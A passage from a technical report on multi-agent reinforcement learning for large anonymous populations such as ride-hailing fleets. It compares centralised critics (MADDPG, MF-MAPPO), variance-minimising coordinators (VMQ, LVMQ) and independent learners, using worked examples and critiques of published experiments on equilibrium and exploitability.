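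The extra inputs let the critic keep learning from old samples while the policies change. For an independent learner, old samples become misleading. If other drivers start going North, a driver's earnings there fall for reasons that don't appear in the driver's own data. The extra inputs include everyone's actions, and once those are known, the probabilities of what happens next don't depend on which policies produced them.

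In one of Lowe and colleagues' tests, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and has to direct a listener to it. After 25,000 episodes, the listener trained with MADDPG reached the target 84% of the time. Several standard methods without a centralised critic failed to learn the task, and the listeners they trained ignored the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks. All the test games had only a few agents.

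Lowe and colleagues also describe two variants:

- *Inferred policies.* The target in step 2 uses the other agents' policies. If the trainer doesn't have access to these, each agent can fit a model of every other agent's policy to that agent's past actions. In the speaker and listener task, this worked as well as using the true policies, even though the fitted model of the listener was quite inaccurate. With 1,000 drivers it would take 999,000 models, so it's lucky that a simulator makes them unnecessary.
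- *Policy ensembles.* Each agent trains several sub-policies, two or three in the experiments, and uses one at random in each episode. The others then can't specialise against a single fixed opponent. Agents with ensembles beat agents with single policies in the competitive games.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that few people still use MADDPG itself, though centralised critics are now widely used.

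### How the critic grows with the fleet

Suppose a city has 20 zones and drivers choose between 5 actions. Describing one driver's zone and action with a yes-or-no input for each possibility takes 25 numbers, so a critic for 1,000 drivers has 25,000 inputs. If its first layer has 64 units, that layer has 1.6 million weights. Each driver needs a critic, so the first layers have 1.6 billion weights in total, and doubling the number of drivers quadruples that total.

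Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that the input to MADDPG's critic grows in proportion to $N$, and suggest a critic that considers only nearby agents. Jeloka and colleagues left MADDPG out of their experiments with large teams because of this growth.

In an anonymous game, most of this input is also redundant because only the counts matter, and the network would have to learn that from data.

With counts, the critic takes 100 inputs, one for each combination of zone and action, plus 25 that describe the driver whose value it estimates. The total is 125 for a fleet of any size. If the drivers have the same reward function and policy, they can share one critic, with 8,000 weights in its first layer.

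### A count-based critic for 8,000 taxis

Nguyen and colleagues built their method around counts. Their model is a *collective Dec-POMDP*, a cooperative, anonymous decision problem in which agents observe different things. Let $n_t(x,a)$ be the number of taxis in zone $x$ taking action $a$ at time $t$, and let $o_x$ be what a taxi in that zone observes about the counts around it. They approximate the value of the whole fleet's situation by a sum over zones and actions:

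$$Q_t\approx\sum_{x,a}n_t(x,a)\,f(x,a,o_x)$$

The gradient for the shared policy then has the same form:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\sum_{x,a}n_t(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid x,o_x)\,f(x,a,o_x)\Big]$$

Both formulas depend on the taxis only through counts. The trainer can sample the counts directly and never has to simulate an individual taxi.

How they trained $f$ mattered a great deal. One option is to compare the sum with the fleet's total earnings, but it's hard to tell from a single total which zone or action was responsible. The other is to fit each $f(x,a,o_x)$ to the expected earnings of a taxi in zone $x$ that takes action $a$. In tests on data from a large Asian city with 81 zones and 48 half-hour periods, the second option, combined with the gradient above, was the most reliable of four combinations, and two of the others didn't converge.

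The objective in Nguyen and colleagues' paper is the fleet's total profit, but the update that worked best seems to optimise something else. It reinforces an action according to what a taxi taking it can expect to earn, and ignores how much that taxi's arrival reduces the others' earnings. In the flat-pay city, a rule like this would keep sending drivers North, past the share that maximises total pay, until the fleet reached the equilibrium. The paper doesn't measure exploitability, so we can't tell how close its taxi policies came to an equilibrium.

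The policies can also use counts. When taxis observed the number of taxis and the demand in their own and neighbouring zones, the fleet's profit was 64% higher than when they knew only which zone they were in. With this many inputs, an older method that stored its policy as a table hadn't converged after 30,000 iterations, and its result was worse than it was with fewer.

*The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) explains why tables have such trouble. Counting makes the description of a game much smaller, but the number of possible policies explodes if they are defined over counted observations and actions. Karabulut and Braun instead let each agent keep an ordinary policy based on its own observations, and count how many agents follow each policy. With 12 agents and 8 possible policies each, there are 50,388 ways to divide the agents among the policies, compared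 with about 69 billion ways to assign a policy to each agent. The agents share a single reward, so the method as presented finds the best joint plan rather than an equilibrium.

### Why a centralised critic doesn't guarantee an equilibrium

A centralised critic makes each agent's learning target steadier, but all the agents still update their policies at once. Each update is an improvement only if the other agents' policies stay fixed.

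Suppose fare dodgers and ticket inspectors each choose between two zones, North and South. Dodgers want to avoid inspectors, and inspectors want to find dodgers. A dodger's payoff in a zone is minus the share of inspectors there, and an inspector's payoff is the share of dodgers there. Let $u$ be the share of dodgers in North minus the share in South, and let $v$ be the same difference for inspectors. Choosing North over South then changes a dodger's payoff by $-v$ and an inspector's by $u$. The only equilibrium is $u=v=0$, with both groups evenly split.

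Now give everyone a perfect critic, and let both groups adjust their policies in proportion to these gains, with step size $\eta$:

$$u\leftarrow u-\eta v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta u$$

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies $u^2+v^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the policies circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. With $\eta=0.1$, an initial imbalance of 0.1 grows to 1 after about 460 steps, by which point whole groups are crowding into one zone. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. The critic is already exact, so a more accurate one can't help.

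In the two-zone city, simultaneous learning does converge if the steps are small enough, because crowding pushes drivers back towards the even split. Whether it converges therefore depends mostly on the game. Even when it does, the gradient shows only that no small change to the actor would help, and a very different policy might still earn more.

The policies in step 2 also change during training. MADDPG's critic is given the current actions, but the value it estimates also depends on the other agents' later actions, which change as those agents learn.

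Lowe and colleagues' experiments don't test for equilibrium. In the competitive games, they played MADDPG agents against agents trained with DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. MADDPG therefore beat DDPG, but a best response to the MADDPG policies might have done much better than DDPG did. Lowe and colleagues introduced ensembles because agents can overfit to their competitors and fail when those competitors change strategy.

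A centralised critic doesn't always help, even when agents cooperate. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this in theory and in experiments.

### Team rewards lead to a different goal

Many popular CTDE methods assume that all agents share an objective. QMIX learns a value for each agent and combines these into a team value that never falls when an agent's value rises. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) usually trains its actors with a critic that receives the global state and the team's reward, as the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes.

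These methods would train drivers to follow the revenue-maximising plan if the reward were total revenue. In the flat-pay city, drivers under that plan earn 0.36 on average, but a driver who always went North would earn 0.6, so even a perfectly trained team policy has an exploitability of 0.24, which more training wouldn't reduce.

MAPPO can be adapted by changing the reward. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) used it in competitive and mixed games with a separate critic for each agent, as in MADDPG. This removes the conflict over goals, but not the problem of agents updating simultaneously. QMIX is harder to adapt because it needs a single team value to divide among the agents.

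Methods like QMIX can also fail to find the best policy for the team. Bhustali and colleagues tested a range of cooperative methods on maintaining a four-component system, small enough to compute a nearly optimal central plan. On average, decentralised policies did 0.3% worse than this plan when all four components had to work, and 10.3% worse when one working component was enough. An analysis of a simplified one-step version shows that building a team value from individual values can lead to a suboptimal plan when components can substitute for each other. Cars that could all serve the same passenger have a similar coordination problem.

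### MF-MAPPO: two large teams

Jeloka and colleagues' MF-MAPPO adapts MAPPO to two large teams with directly opposed interests. Each team has one shared actor, which takes an agent's local state and both teams' distributions as input, and one critic, which takes only the two distributions. The critic needs no local state because teammates all receive the same reward. A critic for self-interested drivers would also need the driver's own zone, since drivers in different zones can expect different future rewards.

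The first test of MF-MAPPO was a version of rock-paper-scissors between two teams, Blue and Red. Every agent is at rock, paper or scissors, and at each step it can stay or move to the next one. Blue's agents all start at rock and Red's at paper. In equilibrium, Blue loses by a third of a point. MF-MAPPO's policies gave Blue an average score of -0.331, and exploitability was 0.002 for Blue and 0.004 for Red. A version whose critic also received every agent's state scored -0.342 and took 3 hours 21 minutes to train instead of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the extra information didn't help.

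The second game is a battlefield on a grid. Blue's agents try to reach a target that Red's agents can't enter, and Red's try to stop them. An agent risks deactivation when the other team outnumbers its own in the same cell. The score is the percentage of Blue's agents that reach the target, and it averaged about 76 when both teams used MF-MAPPO. Exploitability was 4.7 for Blue's policy and 26.1 for Red's, the latter about a third of the average score.

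The training losses had levelled off, so by the usual signs training had succeeded. Jeloka and colleagues suggest several explanations for the remaining gap:

- The game may have no equilibrium. They prove that one exists if the rewards have a certain convex-concave shape and agents' movements don't depend on the population. On the battlefield, the other agents affect who gets deactivated.
- Since Red can't enter the target, its policy may be more constrained and easier to exploit.
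- Approximation error, limited exploration and a bonus for random behaviour during training may all have contributed.

They don't choose among these causes, because their experiment was too limited to separate them. The difference between the games at least fits the earlier warning about population-dependent movement, since agents in the rock-paper-scissors game move independently.

In head-to-head play, MF-MAPPO's Red policy also held Blue to its lowest score, or tied for lowest, whichever method had trained Blue. It held one weaker Blue team to 36, while the other Red policies allowed that team between 52 and 65. A policy can therefore win a tournament and still be easy to exploit.

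### Coalitions that observe each other

*Mean-field-type games* also have large coalitions whose members cooperate, but there can be more than two coalitions and their interests needn't be directly opposed. A central player chooses the policy for each coalition, and at equilibrium no coalition can gain by changing its policy alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (Shao, Shen and Laurière, 2024) compares learners that observe every coalition's distribution with learners that observe only their own coalition's.

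In the smallest game, with three positions, they used *Nash Q-learning*. At each step, the learners treat their current value estimates as the payoffs of a one-step game, compute an equilibrium of that game, and use its value to update their estimates. They proved that this method converges under strong conditions on the one-step games. It also needs a grid over the possible distributions, which soon becomes too large, so they used neural networks in the other three games, without a convergence proof.

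| Game | Exploitability, own distribution only | Exploitability, all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| One coalition follows another between three positions | 2,355 | 471 |
| Two coalitions spread out through four rooms | 3.13 | 2.16 |
| Four coalitions chase each other in a chain | 131 | 39 |
| Two coalitions move to separate targets | 2.69 | 1.39 |

The rewards have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Observing the other coalitions cut exploitability by 31% to 80%, but more than two-thirds of it remained in the four-room game. Shao and colleagues had to train the best responses, and an imperfect best response makes exploitability look lower than it is.

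The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of central training, because the better-informed policies take the other coalitions' distributions as input both during training and when they run. In the four-room game, one coalition could see which room the other was in and avoid it. A driver who can't observe the rest of the city wouldn't get this benefit from a better critic alone.

Jeloka and colleagues tried Shao and colleagues' neural-network method on their own games. It trained for over 60 hours on rock-paper-scissors without reaching the equilibrium, and its Blue team scored zero in the battlefield game. They couldn't stabilise it despite extensive tuning. They attribute the poor results to the method considering only a team's own policy, which makes it respond poorly to opponents. Its critic receives every coalition's distribution but only its own coalition's action. Unlike MADDPG's critic,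 it therefore has a learning target that shifts whenever the other coalitions change their policies.

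## Training with a central coordinator that evens out agents' earnings

A centralised critic helps each driver judge its own actions, but it doesn't test whether all the policies together form an equilibrium. Verma and Varakantham start instead from the fact that, in every equilibrium of a game with very small, identical agents, drivers in the same zone expect the same long-run earnings. A trainer who sees every driver's estimated earnings can measure how unequal they are, and a central coordinator can learn to suggest actions that reduce the differences. The method has two versions, VMQ (value variance minimisation Q-learning) from 2020 and its "local variance" successor, LVMQ, from 2022.

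### The stochastic non-atomic congestion game

In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources such as roads, and each resource costs more as more agents use it. Verma and Varakantham's 2020 paper adds local states and random movement, which gives a *stochastic non-atomic congestion game*. In this report's notation, it consists of:

- **Agents.** They form a continuum with a total mass of 1, and each single agent has a mass of zero.
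- **States.** Each agent has a local state $x$, and the global state is the population distribution $\mu$.
- **Actions.** The mass of agents in $x$ who take action $a$ is $m(x,a)$. The full list of these masses, $m$, is the *joint action*.
- **Rewards.** An agent in $x$ who takes action $a$ receives $r_x(\mu,\phi(a))$, where $\phi(a)=\sum_x m(x,a)$ is the total mass taking that action from anywhere.
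- **Transitions.** The agent moves to $x'$ with probability $p(x'\mid x,a,\mu,m)$.

Each agent $i$ can have a different policy $\pi_i(a\mid x,\mu)$. For an agent whose policy picks action $a$, the value is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up:

$$V_i(x,\mu)=r_x(\mu,\phi(a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(x',\mu')\big]$$

The 2020 paper describes the reward as non-decreasing in $\phi$. This looks like a mistake carried over from costs, since a congestion reward should fall as more agents choose the action. The results below don't depend on it.

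### Why values are equal at equilibrium

The proof takes three steps.

1. One agent has no mass, so if that agent changes policy, none of the masses in $\mu$ or $m$ change. Every other agent's rewards and movements stay as they were.
2. A policy's value therefore depends on the local state it starts from and on what the population does, but not on which agent uses it.
3. Suppose two drivers in North expect 12 and 10. The driver on 10 could copy the other's policy and expect 12. That driver wasn't playing a best response, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

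At equilibrium, all agents of the same type in the same local state have the same value. Drivers can still behave differently, since two routes may pay equally well. Values can also differ between zones.

In the related model of *Sensitivity Analysis for Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (2019), a single agent also has no effect on the population, and all agents achieve their lowest possible expected cost at equilibrium. In *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (2024), drivers choose among repositioning cycles, and every cycle in use earns them the same rate at equilibrium.

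### Agents of small but non-zero size

A real driver has a small effect on the others. Verma and Varakantham (2022) consider two classes of reward function for such agents, R1 and R2. They extend the equal-value result to R1 by induction over time steps. The proof omits the case where two drivers from the same zone move to different zones, where their values may differ. For R2, they provide experiments but no proof.

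The copying argument gives a weaker result without induction. Let $\delta$ be the most by which one agent's change of policy can alter another agent's value. Suppose agents $i$ and $j$ are in the same local state, and let primes mark their values after $j$ copies $i$. At equilibrium,

$$V_j\ \ge\ V_j'\ =\ V_i'\ \ge\ V_i-\delta$$

The first step holds because $j$ can't gain by deviating. The equality holds because the two agents now have the same policy and starting point. So values in a zone differ by at most $\delta$, which is small in a large fleet unless the game magnifies small disturbances.

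Agents' earnings needn't be exactly equal at an equilibrium. Suppose 1,001 drivers leave an airport for North or South, and each earns 1 minus the share of drivers in their zone. With 501 in North and 500 in South, the southern drivers earn 1/1,001 more. This is still an exact equilibrium, because a northern driver who switched would make South as crowded as North had been and gain nothing.

In an approximate equilibrium, values in a zone can differ by at most $\epsilon+\delta$, which limits their variance to $(\epsilon+\delta)^2/4$. A variance above this limit therefore proves that some agent can gain by deviating, but agents may also be able to gain when the variance is small.

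### How VMQ trains the drivers and the coordinator

Each driver has a network $Q_i(\mu,x,a)$ that estimates long-run earnings from taking action $a$ now and the best actions afterwards. The coordinator has two networks. One is a policy, $c(\mu)$, which suggests what share of each zone's drivers should take each action. The other, $\sigma(\mu,m)$, predicts the variance in drivers' values that follows from a joint action. One step of VMQ works as follows:

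1. For every driver, the trainer takes the highest Q-value available in that driver's zone as the driver's value.
2. The trainer computes the variance of these values within each zone and averages over the zones. Call the result $w$.
3. The coordinator suggests a joint action, $c(\mu)$.
4. Each driver follows the suggestion with probability $\epsilon_1$, by drawing an action from the suggested shares. Otherwise, the driver takes a random action with probability $\epsilon_2$ and the action with the highest Q-value with probability $1-\epsilon_2$.
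5. The drivers act, collect their rewards and move. Each driver's experience goes into that driver's replay buffer. The coordinator's buffer receives $\mu$, $w$, the next distribution $\mu'$ and the joint action $m$ that the drivers really took, which usually differs from the suggestion.
6. From time to time, the trainer updates the networks on samples from the buffers.

The driver's loss is the usual one for Q-learning. As with MADDPG, bars mark slowly changing copies of the networks:

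$$\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q_i(\mu',x',a')-Q_i(\mu,x,a)\Big)^2$$

The variance network has a loss of the same form, with variance in place of reward:

$$\Big(w+\gamma\,\bar\sigma\big(\mu',\bar c(\mu')\big)-\sigma(\mu,m)\Big)^2$$

The trainer then adjusts the coordinator's policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta c(\mu)\;\nabla_m\sigma(\mu,m)\Big|_{m=c(\mu)}$$

This is MADDPG's actor update with the sign reversed, because the coordinator wants its critic's prediction to go down.

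The coordinator affects the drivers only through step 4, by changing which actions they try and how crowded the zones are during training. It never changes anyone's pay. After training, each driver keeps the Q-network and acts without the coordinator's suggestions.

### One step with numbers

Suppose two drivers in North have values of 10 and 12, and three in South have values of 7, 7 and 10. The variance is 1 in North and 2 in South, so $w=1.5$. (Each zone counts equally, however few drivers it has.)

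With $\epsilon_1=0.4$ and $\epsilon_2=0.25$, a driver follows the suggestion with probability 0.40, explores with probability $0.6\times0.25=0.15$, and acts greedily with probability 0.45. If the coordinator suggests that 70% of North's drivers go South, and staying and going South are the only options, a North driver whose Q-values are higher for staying goes South with probability $0.4\times0.7+0.15\times0.5=0.355$.

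Suppose the driver goes South and earns 2, and the best Q-value in the new situation is 9. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target for the driver's network is $2+0.9\times9=10.1$. The update is the same whether the driver went South on the coordinator's suggestion, at random or by choice.

In VMQ, the variance network predicts the long-run total of the variance, with later steps discounted. If the current variance is 1.5 and the network predicts 14 for the next situation, its target is $1.5+0.9\times14=14.1$. LVMQ's network predicts only the current variance, so its target is 1.5. If the variance stayed at 1.5 forever, VMQ's network would learn to output 15 and LVMQ's 1.5.

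LVMQ's shorter target is easier to learn, but the drivers' actions can't affect it because the published algorithm computes the variance before they act. VMQ's published algorithm uses the same order, but an action can still affect its target through the next distribution, $\mu'$. If LVMQ is implemented as written, the variance network could learn only coincidental links between actions and variance, and the coordinator would have no sound gradient to follow. Measuring the variance after the drivers move would fix this, and the actual code may well do so.

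### Equal values without an equilibrium

Verma and Varakantham point out in the 2020 paper that equal values don't guarantee an equilibrium. If all the drivers in the two-zone city start from one depot and go South with probability 0.8, their values have zero variance, but any one of them could earn more by always going North.

With parameter sharing, all drivers use one network, so two drivers in the same zone give it the same inputs and get the same Q-values. The variance between their Q-values is zero before training starts and stays zero however bad the policy is, so the coordinator has nothing to reduce. Adding an agent identifier to the inputs would let the values differ.

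A proper equilibrium condition also has to cover actions that nobody takes. *Online constraint satisfaction for Markov decision process congestion games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses such a condition. Its agents minimise costs, and a distribution is an equilibrium if, at every time and in every state, agents take an action only when no other available action has a lower expected long-run cost. If the whole two-zone fleet goes South, all drivers earn zero and have equal values, so comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal that a driver who took the empty road North would earn 1.

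### Do the drivers learn best responses?

In VMQ, the coordinator evens out the drivers' values, while each driver uses Q-learning to find a best response. But if every driver played a best response, that alone would make an equilibrium, and equal values would follow. So whether VMQ finds an equilibrium depends on the Q-learning. The coordinator can help by steering exploration, but low variance in the drivers' values doesn't show that the Q-learning succeeded.

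One difficulty is that drivers learn to respond to a population that is partly following suggestions. Suppose the drivers choose from the depot at every step, and the coordinator suggests that everyone go South. With the probabilities above, 40% of the fleet goes South on the suggestion and another 7.5% by chance. The two zones pay the same only if 50% of the fleet goes South, so the remaining 2.5% must come from the 45% who act greedily, which happens if South is the greedy choice of about 5.6% of drivers.

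During training, every driver expects to earn 0.5 in either zone, so every driver is playing a best response and the coordinator leaves its suggestion unchanged. When training ends, the suggestions stop, and only 5.6% of drivers go South. Drivers earn 0.944 in South and 0.056 in North, so a driver in North could gain 0.889 by switching.

Phasing out the suggestions would shrink the problem. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ both fell to 0.05 before the policies settled, the same calculation would give a gain of about 0.055. In the 2020 experiments, training stopped once the exploration rate had decayed to 0.05, but it is unclear from the paper whether the rate of following suggestions decayed too.

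Learning from old experience causes a similar difficulty. The 2020 paper describes the drivers as learning best responses to the others' past behaviour. These are best responses to the others' final policies only if behaviour has stopped changing. A direct test would freeze all the policies, remove the coordinator and then train one driver to exploit the rest. The taxi experiments don't include this test, although the 2020 paper computes $\epsilon$ in a small packet-routing game.

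### The taxi experiments

For the taxi simulator, Verma and Varakantham used GPS records from a real fleet to divide a city into zones and generate demand between them. At every step, the simulator assigns trips based on the number of taxis and requests in each zone, and requests expire if no taxi serves them within a few steps. The 2022 experiments used 111 zones, five random seeds, and 1,000 agents that shared 100 networks.

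On the real data, LVMQ's drivers earned about 5–10% more on average than drivers trained with MADDPG, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) or mean-field Q-learning (MFQ). NFSP agents combine a learned best response with an average of their own past play, and MFQ agents learn values against the average action of their neighbours. VMQ had beaten NFSP and MFQ by a similar margin in 2020. The VMQ and LVMQ papers also reported the lowest variance for their own methods.

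The 2020 paper also tested VMQ on synthetic demand, varying the number of requests per driver, whether trips from some zones were longer, and whether demand changed over time.

| Requests per driver per step | Trip lengths | Demand over time | VMQ's average earnings compared with NFSP and MFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Longer from some zones | Changing | About 8–10% higher |
| 0.5 | Similar everywhere | Changing | About 5–10% higher |
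| 0.6 | Longer from some zones | Constant | About 5–10% higher |

VMQ had the lowest variance in all three settings.

Network sharing probably doesn't explain LVMQ's low variance. The 1,000 drivers are spread over 111 zones, or about nine per zone. If ten drivers use each network, any two drivers in a zone have about a 1% chance of sharing one. If all the drivers had shared a single network, the same experiment would have been uninformative about variance.

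The earnings are good evidence that the coordinated drivers found more work, which makes the method attractive to a platform and its drivers. But the earnings don't show that the drivers were closer to an equilibrium, because higher average pay can coincide with a larger incentive to deviate, as in the flat-pay city. The coordinator also used information about the whole fleet, which complicates the comparison with other methods.

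The variance results are closer to the theory, but VMQ is the only method trained explicitly to reduce variance. The 2020 comparison also measures the spread over all agents, whereas the theorem concerns agents in the same local state. Drivers in different zones can have different values at equilibrium, though over a long run they pass through many zones, which should even out some of these differences.

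### Choosing a route one road at a time

Verma and Varakantham also tested VMQ on a road network with two groups of 100 agents. The first group travels from A to B and can take the routes A-B, A-D-B or A-C-D-B. The second travels from E to F and can take E-F, E-C-F or E-C-D-F. Both groups can use the road from C to D, where an agent's payoff falls quickly as traffic grows. Agents choose their next road at every junction, so this game has several steps.

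VMQ had the lowest variance in travel costs for both groups, and the second group's cost was 1.22. The authors treat 1.22 as the equilibrium cost because it is the equilibrium cost in a simpler version where agents choose a whole route at once. They argue that the second group's costs depend only on its own choices and on how many agents in the first group drive to C.

However, the number driving to C changes too. When agents move one road at a time, those who go straight to D reach the road from D to B a step before those who went through C, so the two streams no longer slow each other down. Let $p$ be the share of the first group who go through C. Suppose each road takes one step, each group has mass 1 (which reproduces the authors' equilibrium costs), and none of the second group uses the road from C to D. The first group's two routes then cost the same if

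$$\underbrace{(1-p)+\tfrac{1-p}{3}}_{\text{A to D to B}}\;=\;\underbrace{\tfrac p2+3p+\tfrac p3}_{\text{A to C to D to B}}$$

The solution is $p=8/31$, or about 0.258, compared with 0.187 in the simpler game. The road from C to D then costs about 0.77, which is enough to keep the second group off it. A quarter of that group drives directly from E to F at a cost of $1+0.25=1.25$, and the rest go through C at the same total cost, $0.5+0.75=1.25$.

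On these assumptions, VMQ's 1.22 is about 2% below the equilibrium cost instead of matching it. The difference is small, and we can infer little from it about how much an agent could gain by deviating. But it means the match with 1.22 isn't good evidence for an equilibrium in the multi-step game.

### An earlier coordinator that maximised total earnings

Before VMQ, *Correlated Learning for Aggregation Systems* (Verma and Varakantham, 2019) proposed a coordinator with a different goal. The coordinator learns the joint action that maximises the fleet's total earnings and suggests it to the drivers. Each driver's Q-network takes the suggestion as an input and learns a best response to it.

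The drivers update their networks as if everyone else had followed the suggestion, when in fact the others are also looking for best responses. The paper argues intuitively, without a proof, that this matters little once learning has settled, because a given suggestion then always leads to the same real behaviour and drivers can learn how best to respond to it.

They tested the method with 100 taxis in 111 zones of Singapore, using a separate network for each taxi. Total earnings were about 13–20% higher than with NFSP, MFQ and an independent learner, and about the same as when every driver obeyed a welfare-maximising policy. In a one-step traffic game with 100 agents and 10 routes, the method beat NFSP and MFQ by about 15–18%.

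Earnings varied least in the obedient fleet, because every taxi followed the same policy. But the drivers' learned best responses never converged to that policy. Across tests on synthetic demand, 20–50% of the drivers who played best responses earned more than an obedient driver did. This suggests that many drivers had reason to deviate from the policy with the most equal earnings, though it doesn't measure what a single driver would gain by deviating, since all the drivers were deviating at once.

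### Later work on coordination

No later paper seems to have tested LVMQ independently or extended it directly. More recent work does take up parts of the problem.

*Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (2025) trains a coordinator with an equilibrium as its explicit goal. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a coordinator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only that player's part. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. The coordinator learns by querying the players, and it mixes a finite set of joint actions to keep the problem manageable. This would suit a routing app that continues to give directions, whereas VMQ's drivers must act without a coordinator after training.

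*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) treats low variance in agents' wealth as a goal in its own right. A principal offers contracts to agents, and its objective includes a penalty on the variance of their wealth. A platform that cares about fair pay could likewise penalise variance without claiming that variance measures distance from equilibrium.

The variance of earnings can also be low in a bad equilibrium, such as a wild goose chase. Li and colleagues address the bad equilibria in their ride-hailing model by changing the dispatch rule. Their algorithm uses two matching radii, which limit how far a driver can be from a passenger, and adjusts them to the supply of drivers. They prove that this removes the bad equilibria and leaves a single equilibrium, even with several regions.

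## Training each agent on its own experience

With independent learners, each driver runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on that driver's own zones, choices and earnings, without a coordinator or shared critic. Drivers don't have to exchange any information, so the learning could even happen on their phones while they work. But single-agent algorithms assume that the environment stays the same during learning, and a driver's environment consists largely of other drivers who are also learning.

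### Independent Q-learning and independent PPO

In independent Q-learning, driver $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(x,a)$ of the long-run earnings from taking action $a$ in zone $x$. After earning $r$ and arriving in zone $x'$, the driver updates it with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q_i(x,a)\leftarrow Q_i(x,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(x',a')-Q_i(x,a)\Big)$$

The other drivers don't appear in this formula, but they affect both $r$ and $x'$.

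Suppose all drivers in the two-zone city start with accurate estimates for the 0.8 to 0.2 split, which are 0.2 for South and 0.8 for North. Ignore future rewards and exploration, and set $\alpha=0.1$. Everyone goes North and earns nothing, so the estimate for North shrinks by a tenth at each step. After 14 steps it is below 0.2, and the whole fleet goes South, where everyone again earns nothing. From then on the fleet changes zones at every step, and both estimates sink towards zero, even though a driver who stayed in one zone would earn 1 at every other step.

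Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Exploiting Population Dynamics*, say that independent Q-learning may not converge because of this dependence on other agents' policies. Their method instead computes an approximate equilibrium at every state, and they tested it with two and three agents.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. In independent PPO, each agent has its own actor and critic, as in MADDPG, but the critic sees only that agent's observation. After collecting a batch of experience, the agent works out the advantage $A$ of each action it took, meaning how much more it earned than the critic predicted. If $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, the actor maximises the average of

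$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

where clipping replaces any $\rho$ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $c=0.1$, an action that had a probability of 0.2 and turned out well brings no further benefit once its probability passes 0.22.

The clipping was designed to keep a single agent's learning stable, but it also slows changes in the whole population's behaviour. If all drivers go North with probability 0.2 and find that it gives a higher reward, training on one batch raises the share going North to roughly 0.22, whereas Q-learners would all switch to North at once. The drivers then collect new data before updating their policies again.

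### What a large population averages out

Much of what other agents do while learning is random, because they explore and each learns from different experiences. In a large fleet, these individual changes in behaviour mostly cancel out, but changes that all agents make together do not.

To see the difference, split the change in driver $i$'s probability of going North into a common part $C$ and an individual part $Z_i$, which averages zero and is independent across drivers. The variance of the change in North's expected share is then

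$$\mathrm{Var}(C)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{N}$$

If the individual part has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the common part 0.05, the share's standard deviation is 0.107 with 10 drivers, 0.051 with 1,000, and still 0.050 with a million.

The Q-learners above were an extreme case, because their estimates were identical, so only the common part was left. Exploration would have helped, since a driver who tried the empty zone would have earned 1 and stopped moving with the others. Letting only some drivers reconsider at a time also helps. If a random tenth of the drivers in the worse-paid zone switch at each step, South's share falls from 0.8 to 0.72 after one step, and from the fifth step on it stays between about 0.47 and 0.53. The zones' pay then differs by about 0.05.

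### Stage learning

The stage learners that Kash and colleagues studied avoid a shifting environment by all keeping the same action throughout a stage, except when they explore. In each round, an agent explores an alternative action with probability $\epsilon$ (an exploration rate, not the $\epsilon$ of an approximate equilibrium). A stage lasts $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, so a smaller $\epsilon$ gives the agent more trials of each alternative. With five actions and $\epsilon=0.05$, a stage has 400 rounds and an agent tries each alternative about five times. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a stage has 10,000 rounds and the agent tries each alternative about 25 times.

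Their theorem assumes an infinite population with one payoff function, payoffs that change gradually with the population's behaviour, and a game in which repeated approximate best responses converge. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, all but a small fraction of the agents learn an approximate best response in every stage. The number of stages depends on the game and doesn't grow with the number of agents. Kash and colleagues expect essentially the same result for a large finite population. They can treat newcomers as agents who made a mistake in the previous stage.

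The simulations show the effect of averaging. In one game, agents chose an effort level from 0 to 19, and their payoff depended on their own effort and the average effort of the others. With two agents using stage learning, behaviour was chaotic because each kept responding to the other's mistakes. Ten agents learned successfully but still made frequent mistakes. With a hundred, mistakes were rare, and almost all of the remaining distance from equilibrium came from deliberate exploration. When payoffs depended on one randomly chosen partner's effort instead of the average, learning took around 20,000 rounds because each payoff revealed little about the population.

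The theorem doesn't cover games with local states, which is a serious limitation for taxis. With 20 zones, 5 actions and $\epsilon=0.05$, trying every action in every zone once takes roughly $20\times5/0.05=2{,}000$ rounds. Q-learning typically needs hundreds of trials of each combination, so each stage would take hundreds of thousands of rounds.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Kash and colleagues suggest that agents could base their choices on all past stages, not just the last, as in fictitious play. This can work in games where best responses alone cycle. In the two-zone city, drivers who respond to the average of past crowding still switch zones, but each switch moves the average less than the one before, and the average approaches an even split.

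*Neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP) is a version of this for agents with neural networks. Heinrich and Silver introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016). Each agent has a Q-network, which learns a best response to the others, and an average-policy network, which learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. Training repeats these steps:

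1. At the start of an episode, the agent chooses which network to follow. It follows the Q-network with probability $\eta$, the *anticipatory parameter*, and the average-policy network otherwise.
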